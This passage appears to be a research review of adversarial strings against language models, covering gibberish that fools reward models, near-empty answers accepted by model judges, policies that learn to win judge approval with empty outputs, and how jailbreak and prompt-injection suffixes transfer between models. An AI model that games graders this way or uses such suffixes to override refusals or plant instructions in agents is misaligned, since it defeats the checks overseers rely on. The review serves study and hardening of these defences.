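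A more controlled experiment strengthens the case for artefacts. Bukharin and colleagues relabelled a set of preference pairs with the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which stood in for human judgement. They trained two smaller reward models on those pairs, changing only the random seed that determined the data order. Under a strict test, an attack succeeded if the target reward model scored an answer above average while the stand-in scored it almost two standard deviations below average. When they chose the most promising of four attacks for each prompt, they succeeded on all 128 held-out prompts.

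The two small reward models learned from identical labels, yet a policy could reliably find answers on which they disagreed, so the data do not determine the scores of those answers. The size of the disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but larger disagreements went with worse answers among the adversarial ones (−0.70).

Bukharin and colleagues then used the attacks to improve the reward models. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred and an adversarial one as rejected, and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward models also kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. Adding more adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were not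 very diverse.

If the model had been using the attacked patterns to predict preferences, learning to ignore them should have lowered its accuracy, as adversarial training did for image models on unaltered photographs. Instead, its RewardBench score rose slightly, from 83.29 to 83.99. This suggests that the patterns were not useful features, but the evidence is mild because 1,000 pairs are a small change and a benchmark of ordinary answers may not detect the loss of a rarely used feature.

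Ordinary training against a reward model does not seem to produce gibberish easily. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy without Adv-RM for three times as long as was best for quality, its answers often remained good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting. A policy that starts from fluent text may rarely write anything close to high-scoring gibberish. The scrambling step removes this obstacle by turning fluent text into gibberish from the start.

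### Near-empty answers that model judges accept

Instead of a reward model, developers can use a general language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the answer and often a correct reference answer, and it replies "yes" or "no". A pattern would be predictive for the judge if it came before approving verdicts more often than chance in the judge's training text.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness in model judges when a training run went wrong. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge kept approving them. The researchers then tested ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and similar phrases in several languages. The table shows the false-positive rate, the share of these answers that a judge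 accepted as correct, over five sets of questions.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

(The "worst case" is the near-empty answer and set of questions with the highest rate. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer models.)

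Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the foreign-language phrases work because they look harmless and are common in question-and-answer data. But wrong solutions begin with the same phrases as right ones, so the phrases should predict little about correctness.

A better explanation may be that the larger Qwen judge was in effect checking whether the reference fits the question. The reference does fit, and a near-empty answer contains nothing to contradict it. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt and left only the answer and the reference, the judge's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on primary-school maths and from 78.7% to 2.8% on secondary-school maths. If the near-empty answers themselves carried a signal of correctness, the judge should have kept accepting them without the question. On general reasoning questions, however, the rate fell only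 from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts had inconsistent effects. This lowered the larger Qwen judge's rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of mixed questions, but raised the smaller one's rate from 12.8% to 87.6% on primary-school maths.

Training helped much more. An existing judge, made by training Qwen2.5 7B on 160,000 graded answers, accepted 1.1% of the near-empty answers on average. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples that contained only the first sentence of a solution, labelled them all as wrong, and trained the same base model on the combined data. The new judge accepted 0.1%, and it agreed with people about ordinary answers almost as well as the earlier one (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.90 compared with 0.91). Most of the improvement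 over the untrained model seems to come from training on the original graded answers, although the trained and untrained judges also received different prompts.

### Training a policy against a judge

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched more widely for strings that judges accept. Gradient search usually returns extremely improbable text, so they searched only among short strings to which a language model assigns fairly high probability. A policy might produce such strings on its own during training.

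When strings replaced the whole answer, the judge accepted at least one string, often out of hundreds, for more than 90% of the questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. The median acceptance rate for a single string was only 30.3%. Rates were also lower when Li and colleagues added the string to the end of a wrong answer, at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges and 27.5% for a small Llama judge.

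When the researchers removed every string that contained special symbols, chat-formatting markers, references to the correct answer or verdict words, the false-positive rate of Omni-Judge, a maths judge built on Llama 3, fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Its errors thus came mainly from formatting tokens, which suggests an artefact of how the model separates parts of a conversation. Odd tokens explain little of Qwen3 30B's weakness, since the same filter lowered its rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%. That judge accepted one answer, consisting of an everyday word and a comma, on at least half of the questions in every set.

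The researchers also trained a small policy with Qwen3 30B as the judge to see which of the judge's weaknesses the policy would find without help. They compared the original judge with a hardened version trained to reject many of the strings. Each condition had ten runs of 8,000 answers. A false positive is an answer that the judge approved although it did not contain the correct result.

| | MATH, original | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, hardened |
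|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Runs with 200 or more | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

(MATH contains secondary-school problems and GSM8K primary-school ones.)

The typical benefit is smaller than the means suggest because a few runs had very high false-positive counts. One GSM8K run had 5,629 false positives, most of the total for that condition. The medians still fell by about three quarters or more.

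Across both sets of problems, 88% of the original judge's false positives were empty answers. A few hundred others repeated boilerplate from chat formatting. The policy mostly won approval in the simplest possible way, with answers that people can plainly see are empty.

A larger policy with 7 billion parameters solved more problems but still had between 96 and 191 false positives in each of three runs on MATH, so greater ability reduced false positives without eliminating them. All five runs with a different judge, which writes out its reasoning, failed in another way. When a solution stopped before reaching a final answer, that judge tended to make one up and then approve the solution.

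Hardening reduced errors that the training did not target. Li and colleagues built the training set around short strings and wrong solutions, but the number of empty answers approved also fell, from 11,594 to 74. But when they repeated the search with a different random seed, the new strings still fooled the hardened Qwen judge about 10% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the strings in the first test.

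Omni-Judge's failure rate also depended heavily on the choice of training examples. It failed on 99.9% of the test questions after training on 50 strings, with most of the later additions coming from two types, but on only 4.0% after training on ten strings of varied types.

### Whether preference data leave the scores open

Bukharin and colleagues attribute the high scores of strange answers to limited preference data. If they are right, gibberish can score highly without containing any predictive pattern, because the training loss does not determine the score of text unlike anything in the training pairs.

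If this is right, reward models trained on the same pairs should disagree about strange answers much more than about ordinary ones. The experiment with two data orders supports this, although the attack searched for disagreement. A few examples should be enough to change the scores without making the model worse at judging ordinary answers, and about 1,000 adversarial pairs did this for the patterns that Adv-RM had found. Where preference data do not settle a score, the score should partly reflect what the model learned earlier, which fits the traces of base models that Christian and colleagues found.

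On both Skywork models, random token strings averaged 16 to 21 points less than GPT-5's answers and almost never beat them. This is harder to explain if preference data doesn't constrain the scores of gibberish at all, because random strings should then sometimes score well by chance. Training on ordinary answers evidently taught the models something that carries over to most gibberish. It still doesn't constrain the scores of particular strings that a search can find but random sampling cannot.

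Limited data also explain only why such strings can exist, not why one string scores 44 and another −18. The tokens may push the score up through accidents of the model's weights. Alternatively, the model may have learned real signs of a good answer, such as thoroughness or clear structure, and the gibberish may activate its internal representations of them. This would connect the score to useful features, as with suffixes that turn on a list-writing style, but the string itself would still not contain anything that is more common in preferred answers.

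The explanation has to change for model judges, because a general-purpose judge may not have been trained on preference pairs for grading. Lack of practice at grading may play the same role, since ordinary training on graded answers was associated with far fewer false positives. But blank answers and stock phrases are not as far from ordinary text as scrambled code is, and on maths questions the weakness depended heavily on whether the question was included.

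The most direct test for reward models would be to count fragments in preference data. A researcher could attack a model trained on a public set of preference pairs, list the fragments that recur in the gibberish it scores highly, and count how often each occurs in preferred and rejected answers. A fragment that is more common in preferred answers would be a candidate non-robust feature, and the bonus formula would show roughly how much of the score it could explain. If a fragment occurs in neither, its effect would have to come from somewhere else in the model.

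## Whether other models respond to the strings or can learn from them

Most developers of chat models do not release their training data, so researchers often cannot count how frequently a string's fragments occur there. They can use other models as an indirect test. If a string works because it contains a pattern that predicts the label, models trained on similar data should have learned the same pattern, and the string should work on them too. A new model trained on such strings should also be able to learn something about ordinary text. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for both predictions in image classifiers.

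Words like "nobody" transfer well and fooled a held-out classifier trained on the same natural language inference data. Transfer between chat models is harder because they differ in their data, tokenizers and refusal training.

### Transfer among chat models

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that suffixes found on open chat models also worked on closed ones. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this claim on 13 open models. They repeated the search on three groups of source models from the earlier work, then compared how often each target model gave harmful answers with and without the suffixes.

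On average, the suffixes had no effect on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, or on one version of Starling. Some worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Much of the variation was associated with the type of safety training. Six of the 13 models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, were trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes transferred very poorly to these six. They transferred more often to models trained to refuse through fine-tuning alone, which teaches a model to imitate example answers.

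Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model behind Llama 2 7B Chat on answers from the chat version. This copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests across five safety benchmarks, compared with 0% for the chat version. But the search quickly found effective suffixes for the copy, while it had difficulty finding any for the chat version. Both models learned from the same pre-training text, so patterns in that text alone cannot explain the difference. Preference optimisation may have made the chat version rely less on such patterns, or it may just have made its refusals harder to override.

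Suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat either. This is limited evidence for model artefacts, because suffixes found on the 13B model raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points, which is too small an effect to show much about transfer.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reduces this problem by keeping only cases in which the search had some success on the source model, Qwen3-4B. The suffixes push an AI agent to follow instructions planted in the material it reads. On the source model, suffixes tailored to one task succeeded 61.3% of the time, and those meant to be universal succeeded 47.5% of the time. The rates were between 22% and 36% on three larger Qwen models, and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

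A model can respond to a string even when the attack fails to transfer to it. Suppose a request produces a refusal signal of 2 in a model weakly trained to refuse and 5 in a stricter one, and each model refuses whenever its signal is above 0. A suffix that lowers the signal by 3 in both will make only the weaker model comply, although both responded equally. A suffix found on the stricter model has to lower the signal by at least 5, so it would probably work on the weaker one too.

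### What predicts a suffix's success

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) measured this signal directly in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They found 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four chat models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests within one model rather than transfer between models.

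They used four measures. Here r is the refusal direction, a is the model's activation at the end of the request, and a_s is the activation once the suffix is there:

- The request's own refusal signal is a · r.
- The push is a · r − a_s · r, the amount by which the suffix lowers that signal.
- The sideways shift is the length of the change from a to a_s, leaving out the part of the change along r.
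- Similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the new request and the request that the search had used.

The table shows how much the log-odds of success changed when a measure rose by one standard deviation, with each measure analysed separately. A value of 1.28 multiplies the odds by e^1.28, or 3.6, and a value of 3.56 multiplies them by 35.

| Measure | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
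|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Sideways shift | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Request's refusal signal | 0.31 | −1.54 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Similarity of requests | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

(The request's refusal signal was statistically significant only for Vicuna.)

The push had the largest effect in every model. When Ball and colleagues combined the first three measures, the push remained the strongest predictor in all models except Vicuna, where the request's own refusal signal mattered more. The sideways shift's effect turned negative for Vicuna and Llama 2, so its role is unclear. The combined measures and their interactions explained 69% of the variation in success for Qwen but only 19% for Llama 3.2.

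The test of transfer between models was much smaller, with 9,900 pairs in each direction between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the more strongly safety-trained of the two, worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's worked on Llama 3.2, as in the toy case. The push also predicted success on Qwen, with a coefficient of 1.34. Too few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 to show any significant effect.

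The push predicts success, which is not very surprising, since a suffix that lowers a model's refusal signal should make that model refuse less. The result supports the idea that suffixes transfer partly because chat models refuse in similar ways. It doesn't explain why particular tokens lower the signal.

### Other reasons why strings transfer

Models can share weaknesses because developers often build many chat models from the weights of one base model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial strings from a base model transfer best to models fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's internal structure in place, so a weakness that arose by chance in the base model's weights could persist in every model fine-tuned from it.

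In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) showed that this kind of transfer does not require tokens. They searched for soft prompts, which are sequences of embeddings that need not match anything in the vocabulary. Soft prompts found on one model almost never worked on independently developed models, but they transferred consistently among versions of one Llama 3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on three different datasets. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for pairs of these versions and below 0.05 for pairs of independent models.

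Gupta and colleagues explain the difference with a simple mathematical case. Two networks compute the same function, but the second stores its activations in a rotated form. Any change to the input has the same effect on both. Suppose, however, that an attacker finds the most damaging change to the first network's activations and applies it to the second. If the rotation is random, the average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. With 3,000 dimensions, that is about 1.5%, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

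The mathematical case also shows why the transfer of a text string between models can have more than one explanation. The two networks compute the same function, so a string affects both equally, whatever made that function respond to it. Two real models might respond alike because they learned the same pattern from data, or because one inherited the other's quirks.

A model can also acquire weaknesses by training on another model's answers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that adversarial prompts transferred better between two models after one had trained on the other's answers to harmless questions. Many of their prompts were readable, but the finding may help explain the original transfer to GPT-3.5, because Vicuna, one of the source models in that work, was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. This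 explanation overlaps with the data account, since answers are also training data and two models could learn the same patterns from them.

The evidence that a shared tokenizer helps strings transfer between models is weaker. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested suffixes that make models reason at unnecessary length. Suffixes found on a Qwen model lengthened DeepSeek-R1's output by 260 tokens, but those found on a Llama model did not. The paper suggests this is because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen share a tokenizer. However, the Llama suffixes did lengthen the output of OpenAI's o3-mini, by 245 tokens, and models with the same tokenizer often also share data or weights. A shared tokenizer is not sufficient either, since suffixes found on Vicuna had no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, which has the same tokenizer.

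Several of these causes would give two models similar internal representations of text, so researchers have tested whether this similarity predicts transfer. Angell and colleagues compared 20 open models and found no highly similar pair with weak transfer. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) examined suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient and found that the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91 within model families but −0.34 between families. Similarity therefore seems to explain little about how unreadable suffixes transfer between unrelated models.

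Wertheizer and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes both similarity and transfer to overlap in training data, which would favour the data account. The correlation within families cannot confirm this, because related models usually also share a tokenizer and safety training. Their defence is also hard to interpret. They trained models to represent harmful requests differently from another model, and the success rate of transferred suffixes on Mistral fell from 36% to 1.1%. But the training also pushed those representations towards refusal, which could have reduced the success rate by itself.

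A controlled study would train several models from scratch on the same text but with different starting weights, tokenizers and safety training. Strings that exploit patterns in the text should still transfer between these models. Even that result would not be conclusive, because Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on the same correlated inputs can compress them in the same way and so share weaknesses.

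### A relabelling experiment for text

Learning from the strings is a stricter test than transfer because a new model must find something in them that also helps with clean text. A limited search found no published study that ran the relabelling experiment on text.

The closest studies omit the essential step of training a model on labels that don't match the visible words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) trained classifiers on adversarial texts but kept each text's original label, which teaches a classifier to resist the changes rather than learn from them. Duan and colleagues trained models on unnatural instructions, but the answers still matched the visible words.

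Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) use the non-robust feature account to defend text classifiers in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*. They train classifiers to discard non-robust features and report much better robustness with almost no loss of accuracy on clean text. This does not test whether the discarded features are useful, though the small loss suggests that whatever the classifiers discarded was either weakly predictive or redundant.

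A text version of the relabelling experiment could have six steps:

1. Choose a harmless task with public training data, such as sorting news stories into world, sport, business and technology, and train a classifier on it.
2. Give each story the next label in the list as its target, so that every sport story gets the target "business" and every technology story gets "world".
3. For each story, search for a short string that makes the classifier choose the target label. Leave the story's own words unchanged.
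4. Store the story and its string with the target as the label.
5. Train a new classifier on these examples from fresh random weights, preferably with a different tokenizer.
6. Test the new classifier on clean stories, and count both correct answers and shifted ones.

Each story needs its own string. If every story with the target "business" contained the same universal trigger, the new classifier could learn to recognise that trigger, which would not help on clean stories. The strings should also appear at varying positions, so the classifier cannot learn to read one position and ignore the rest.

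Random guessing would be right 25% of the time if the four labels were equally common. As with images, a classifier that learned from the visible content would score close to zero, so a score well above 25% would be evidence that the strings contain useful patterns.

A low score would be harder to interpret, because the new classifier might ignore the strings even if they contain useful patterns. A whole news story predicts its shifted label much more plainly than a few odd tokens do. Random targets would stop the story from predicting the label, but they would also let faint traces of ordinary, robust features leak into the training set, as Goh found with images.

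The patterns might also be too weak to help much individually. The token in the worked example occurs in 12% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, so a classifier that used only this token would be right about 12% of positive reviews and 98% of negative ones, or 55% overall. If it used ten such tokens that occur independently, and answered "positive" whenever at least one was present, it would be right 77% of the time, since 72% of positive reviews contain at least one and 82% of negative reviews contain none. A test set of 10,000 reviews is large enough to distinguish even 55% accuracy from chance, because the standard error is half a percentage point.

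The experiment needs a separate control for readable words, because a string that makes a classifier answer "sport" may simply contain the name of a sport. Researchers could keep the words that people associate with a topic, replace the other tokens in each string with random ones, and train another classifier on the result. If it did as well on clean stories as the classifier trained on the original strings, the readable words would be enough to explain the learning. Researchers could also ban these words from the search, but they should not ban every token that is statistically associated with a label, since that would remove the patterns the experiment is meant to find.

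Meaning can also leak through word fragments, misspellings or translations that a list of banned words would miss. To help detect such leaks, researchers could show the strings without their stories to people and to an unrelated language model. If either guessed the target topic more often than chance, the strings would contain recoverable meaning.

Dropping the stories for which researchers found no working string could also skew the results, because the remaining stories might already resemble their target topics. A sport story about a club's finances, for example, is easy to push towards "business". Eric Wallace's experiment with wrongly labelled images showed that a model can learn from another model's mistakes even when the images are unperturbed. The researchers should therefore train a control classifier on the same stories and target labels, without the strings.

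### Subliminal learning

The closest result to relabelling in language models is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then named cats as its favourite animal much more often than before.

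The student usually starts as a copy of the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, the teacher is a model with an added instruction, and the student is the original model fine-tuned on the teacher's replies.

Nief and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that tokens become entangled, so that making one more likely unavoidably makes unrelated ones more likely. Suppose the model's internal directions for "cat" and the number 738 overlap by 0.1. If a teacher's activations move 5 units towards "cat", its score for 738 rises by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A student with the same weights can match this by moving its activations 0.5 units towards 738, which raises its score for "cat" by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Twenty such numbers would raise it by 1 if their directions did not overlap with each other.

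In a model with different starting weights, the overlaps would be unrelated to the teacher's, so learning the same number frequencies would be as likely to lower the score for "cat" as to raise it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why teacher and student need the same starting weights. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network that turns a trait into a shift in the numbers, and only a student with a matching network can recover the trait from that shift.

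This dependence suggests that the signal is specific to the model. Nothing in ordinary text links 738 to cats, so training only on ordinary text would not teach a model to connect them. The numbers predict the trait in the teacher's output only because the teacher's weights happen to connect the two.

The signal may be quite simple. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with a random draw that matched how often the teacher used each number at the start of a reply. The new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect across four traits and three versions of a small model, so much of the signal there must lie in how often numbers occur rather than in their order. Yet *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier evidence that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the signal. The results may differ because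 shuffling dilutes the signal by mixing the first number with later ones that carry less of the trait, or because the experiments used different models.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile in open models. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how complex it can be. In one experiment, 8.9% of answers named a wolf before training. After training, the share was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

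The effect also depended on the context. A student model trained with an instruction that called it ChatGPT named a wolf in 97.9% of answers under the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. It is less clear how far these findings apply to the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

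The comparison with relabelling fails because the two experiments define success differently. In the image experiment, a newly initialized classifier had to label real photographs correctly. A subliminal student only has to reproduce its teacher's trait, and it can do this using a signal that has no meaning outside the weights they share.

The number sequences also differ from unreadable strings. They were not found by searching for text that changes a model's output, and the student learns to write them rather than classify them. Subliminal learning is therefore not direct evidence of why triggers or suffixes work.

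The choice of starting weights matters in a text relabelling experiment because researchers usually build text classifiers from pre-trained language models. If both classifiers started from the same model, the new classifier might learn from quirks it shared with the old one, and its success on clean stories would be weaker evidence of a pattern in the data.

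## Text strings and image perturbations compared

Without a relabelling experiment on text, the case for non-robust features in strings rests partly on an analogy with images. In both domains, a search finds an input that people label correctly and a model labels wrongly. But text and images differ in what people can see, how many options the search has, and what robust training does. Some of these differences affect whether the reasoning about images applies to text.

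### What the size limit proves

The usual limits on adversarial changes to images allow changes that people can notice, even though the changes are meant to go unnoticed. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, allowed changes of length 6 to ImageNet photographs. This is about 4 of 256 levels for each number if the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a standard-size photograph. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, point out that people can detect changes within such limits. The original content stays mostly intact, and people who notice the change take it for irrelevant noise.

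People can miss an image perturbation, but they always notice an unreadable string. In both cases, they probably don't see how the change relates to the label.

The size limit also helps rule out robust features as the cause of a changed answer, in a way that has no equivalent in text. Changing pixel values by a few levels barely alters a robust feature, such as the outline of a bird, so if that change flips a classifier's answer, the visible content is unlikely to be the cause. Park and colleagues treat it as true by definition that perturbations within the limit yield only non-robust features, although they allow for the slight leakage that Goh described.

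A successful text attack does not support the same inference, because even the smallest possible insertion, a single token, can be a readable word such as "awful". Researchers have to examine a string's contents to find out whether it works through a hidden pattern or a plain one.

Other measures of size don't solve this. Tokens occupy separate points in embedding space, so a small enough limit on embedding distance would prevent all swaps, while a larger one could allow "good" to be swapped for "bad". A limit on how improbable the text may become would exclude gibberish but allow a fluent insult.

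It is hard to say what a change to a chat model's input should preserve. *Position* (2025), an essay on adversarial machine learning, argues that language models have no single well-defined task to secure, so attacks on them are harder to define than small image perturbations.

The closest image counterpart to a trigger is probably a sticker on a photograph. It covers a small part of the picture and leaves the rest unchanged, but anyone can see it, and it may contain something recognisable.

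### Bits in a token and bits in a vector

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can only swap a token for another from a fixed list. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measures this difference in bits. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives an attacker log₂ 50,000, or roughly 16, bits of choice at each position. A token's embedding in the smallest Pythia model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. An attacker who can set this vector directly controls more than 500 times as many bits.

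Fort's hypothesis is that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of input bits, χ (chi), to control one bit of output. If the vocabulary has V tokens and each vector has d numbers of p bits, controlling one vector should determine

κ = d p / (χ log₂ V)

tokens of output. He tested this by searching for inputs that made models continue random text with a random sequence of tokens. The table gives his results for the smallest Pythia model.

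| | Replacing tokens | Changing vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Bits available per position | About 16 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens controlled per position | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Input bits needed per output bit | 8.3 | 21.7 |

An attacker had to replace about eight tokens to determine one token of output, but could determine about 24 with one vector. Each replaced token therefore determined about 0.005 times as much output as a vector did, which is fairly close to the 0.002 predicted from the bit counts, given how simple the theory is. Per bit, tokens gave more control than vectors, which Fort attributes to the model's training on tokens rather than arbitrary vectors.

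The evidence has some limits. The token search filled each position only once, in order, so a more thorough search might have needed fewer tokens. Fort did not limit the size of the changes to vectors, whereas image researchers limit the size of changes to pixels. Across eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the number of input bits needed per output bit ranged from 15 to 49, so χ is only roughly constant.

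Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has five possible settings, or 2.3 bits, if it can change by up to 2 levels in either direction. A perturbation of the whole image can therefore carry about 7,100 bits, while specifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3. Twenty input tokens can carry about 310 bits, as many as it takes to specify twenty random output tokens, but at the rate Fort measured they could determine only two or three.

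This fits Cherepanova and Zou's finding that 20-token strings produced predictable text far more often than they produced random sequences, since predictable text takes fewer bits to specify.

Counting the bits an attacker controls helps explain why attacks exist, but not what they contain. An attacker with enough bits can exploit patterns from the training data or accidental properties of the model's weights.

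The count also makes universal triggers look surprising. When Fort required one change to work in several contexts, each with its own target text, the length of text it could control fell in proportion to the number of contexts. Suppose a classifier's answers to 1,000 sentence pairs were independent of one another. Forcing one of three labels on all of them would take about 1,000 × 1.6 = 1,600 bits, but choosing one word from a vocabulary of 28,000 provides only 15. Yet "nobody" changes the answer for about 99% of entailment pairs. The classifier must respond to the word in nearly the same way each time, as it would if it had learned an association with the word. (A quirk that affected every input alike would have the same result.)

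Work on compression suggests that a vector can control a model without conveying meaning in the usual way. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that a model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly from a single vector. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) argues that if such a vector encoded the text's meaning, a model given the vector should keep its usual abilities on other tasks, but reports that the model lost some of them.

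### Why text search lagged behind

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), attacks through images succeeded where attacks through text mostly failed. The paper tested two text searches on the chat model Vicuna. With up to 30 tokens placed after the question, one search produced toxic output in 8% of cases and the other in 1%. Adversarial images succeeded every time against four models that accept both images and text, including versions of MiniGPT-4, which is built on Vicuna. The attack did not tightly limit how much the image could change, but the changes it found were small.

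The failures on text could have meant that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They ran the older model GPT-2 on a very large number of token sequences and recorded those that made it produce an unlikely next token. They then tested whether each search could make GPT-2 produce the same tokens. The better search solved 11.1% of the cases, or 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. The other solved 3.1% and 9.5%.

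The text searches missed strings that existed, so their failure on Vicuna was weak evidence that the model was robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would succeed.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which appeared later that year, confirmed this for several chat models. Gradient-guided search could also make models write specific sentences, although Cherepanova and Zou found that fine-tuning a model to forget certain content made this harder.

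The gap between text and image attacks has narrowed but not closed. Meade and colleagues had difficulty finding adversarial suffixes for Llama 2 7B Chat. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. Strings of eight tokens or fewer cut the performance of two ordinary language models by more than 20%, but neither diffusion model's performance fell that much.

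The paper attributes the diffusion models' resistance to incoherent rather than small gradients, since their gradients were at least as large as those of the ordinary models. The attacks may therefore have failed because the search was weak, as in 2023. The paper claims resistance only to short gradient-based attacks and does not test longer strings or attacks designed for diffusion models.

A low attack success rate on text is poor evidence that text models have fewer non-robust features than image models, because the strings may just be harder to find than image perturbations.

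### Perturbations that work on every image

The direct counterpart of a universal trigger in images is a single perturbation that pushes many photographs towards one class. Park and colleagues compared these universal perturbations with ordinary ones, each made for a single photograph, using ten groups of ImageNet classes, such as birds, cars and fungi.

When magnified, the universal perturbations showed patterns that people could recognise, such as the heads of dogs and cats. The patches that most often fooled the classifier on their own were also the easiest to recognise. Universal perturbations still had some effect after being shifted across the image, while ordinary ones did no better than chance once shifted by more than eight pixels.

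Universal perturbations are more recognisable than ordinary ones, but they taught a new classifier less. Park and colleagues ran the relabelling experiment with random targets and got 74.5% accuracy on clean images from ordinary perturbations and 23.2% from universal ones, where chance is 10%. They then varied the number of photographs on which each perturbation had to fool the classifier.

| Photographs per perturbation | Accuracy on clean images |
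|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

Recognisable patterns became obvious only at about 64 photographs, after most of the useful signal was gone. Losing signal therefore does not bring a proportionate gain in readability.

Universal text triggers resemble universal image perturbations in some ways. Many of the triggers are readable, and those for contract clauses worked at three different positions. The trigger "nobody" also transfers almost perfectly between classifiers trained on the same natural language inference data. Universal image perturbations, though, transferred much less well than ordinary ones, even to a network with the same architecture and different starting weights.

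Most of the evidence linking strings to patterns in a dataset comes from universal triggers, because researchers could count how often their words appear in it. If text behaves like images, universal triggers are the kind of attack least likely to reveal hidden features, and strings made for a single input would be better to study. In a relabelling experiment, a new classifier should learn more from such strings than from universal triggers.

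### Readable gradients

Adversarial training also changes what image attacks look like. The gradient for a class looks like noise in a standard image classifier, but in a robust one it tends to show something people associate with the class. Researchers call this perceptually aligned gradients. It fits the non-robust feature account, since a classifier that no longer relies on brittle patterns has to rely on patterns people can see. If the account holds for text, strings that fool a robust text model should be more readable than strings that fool a standard one.

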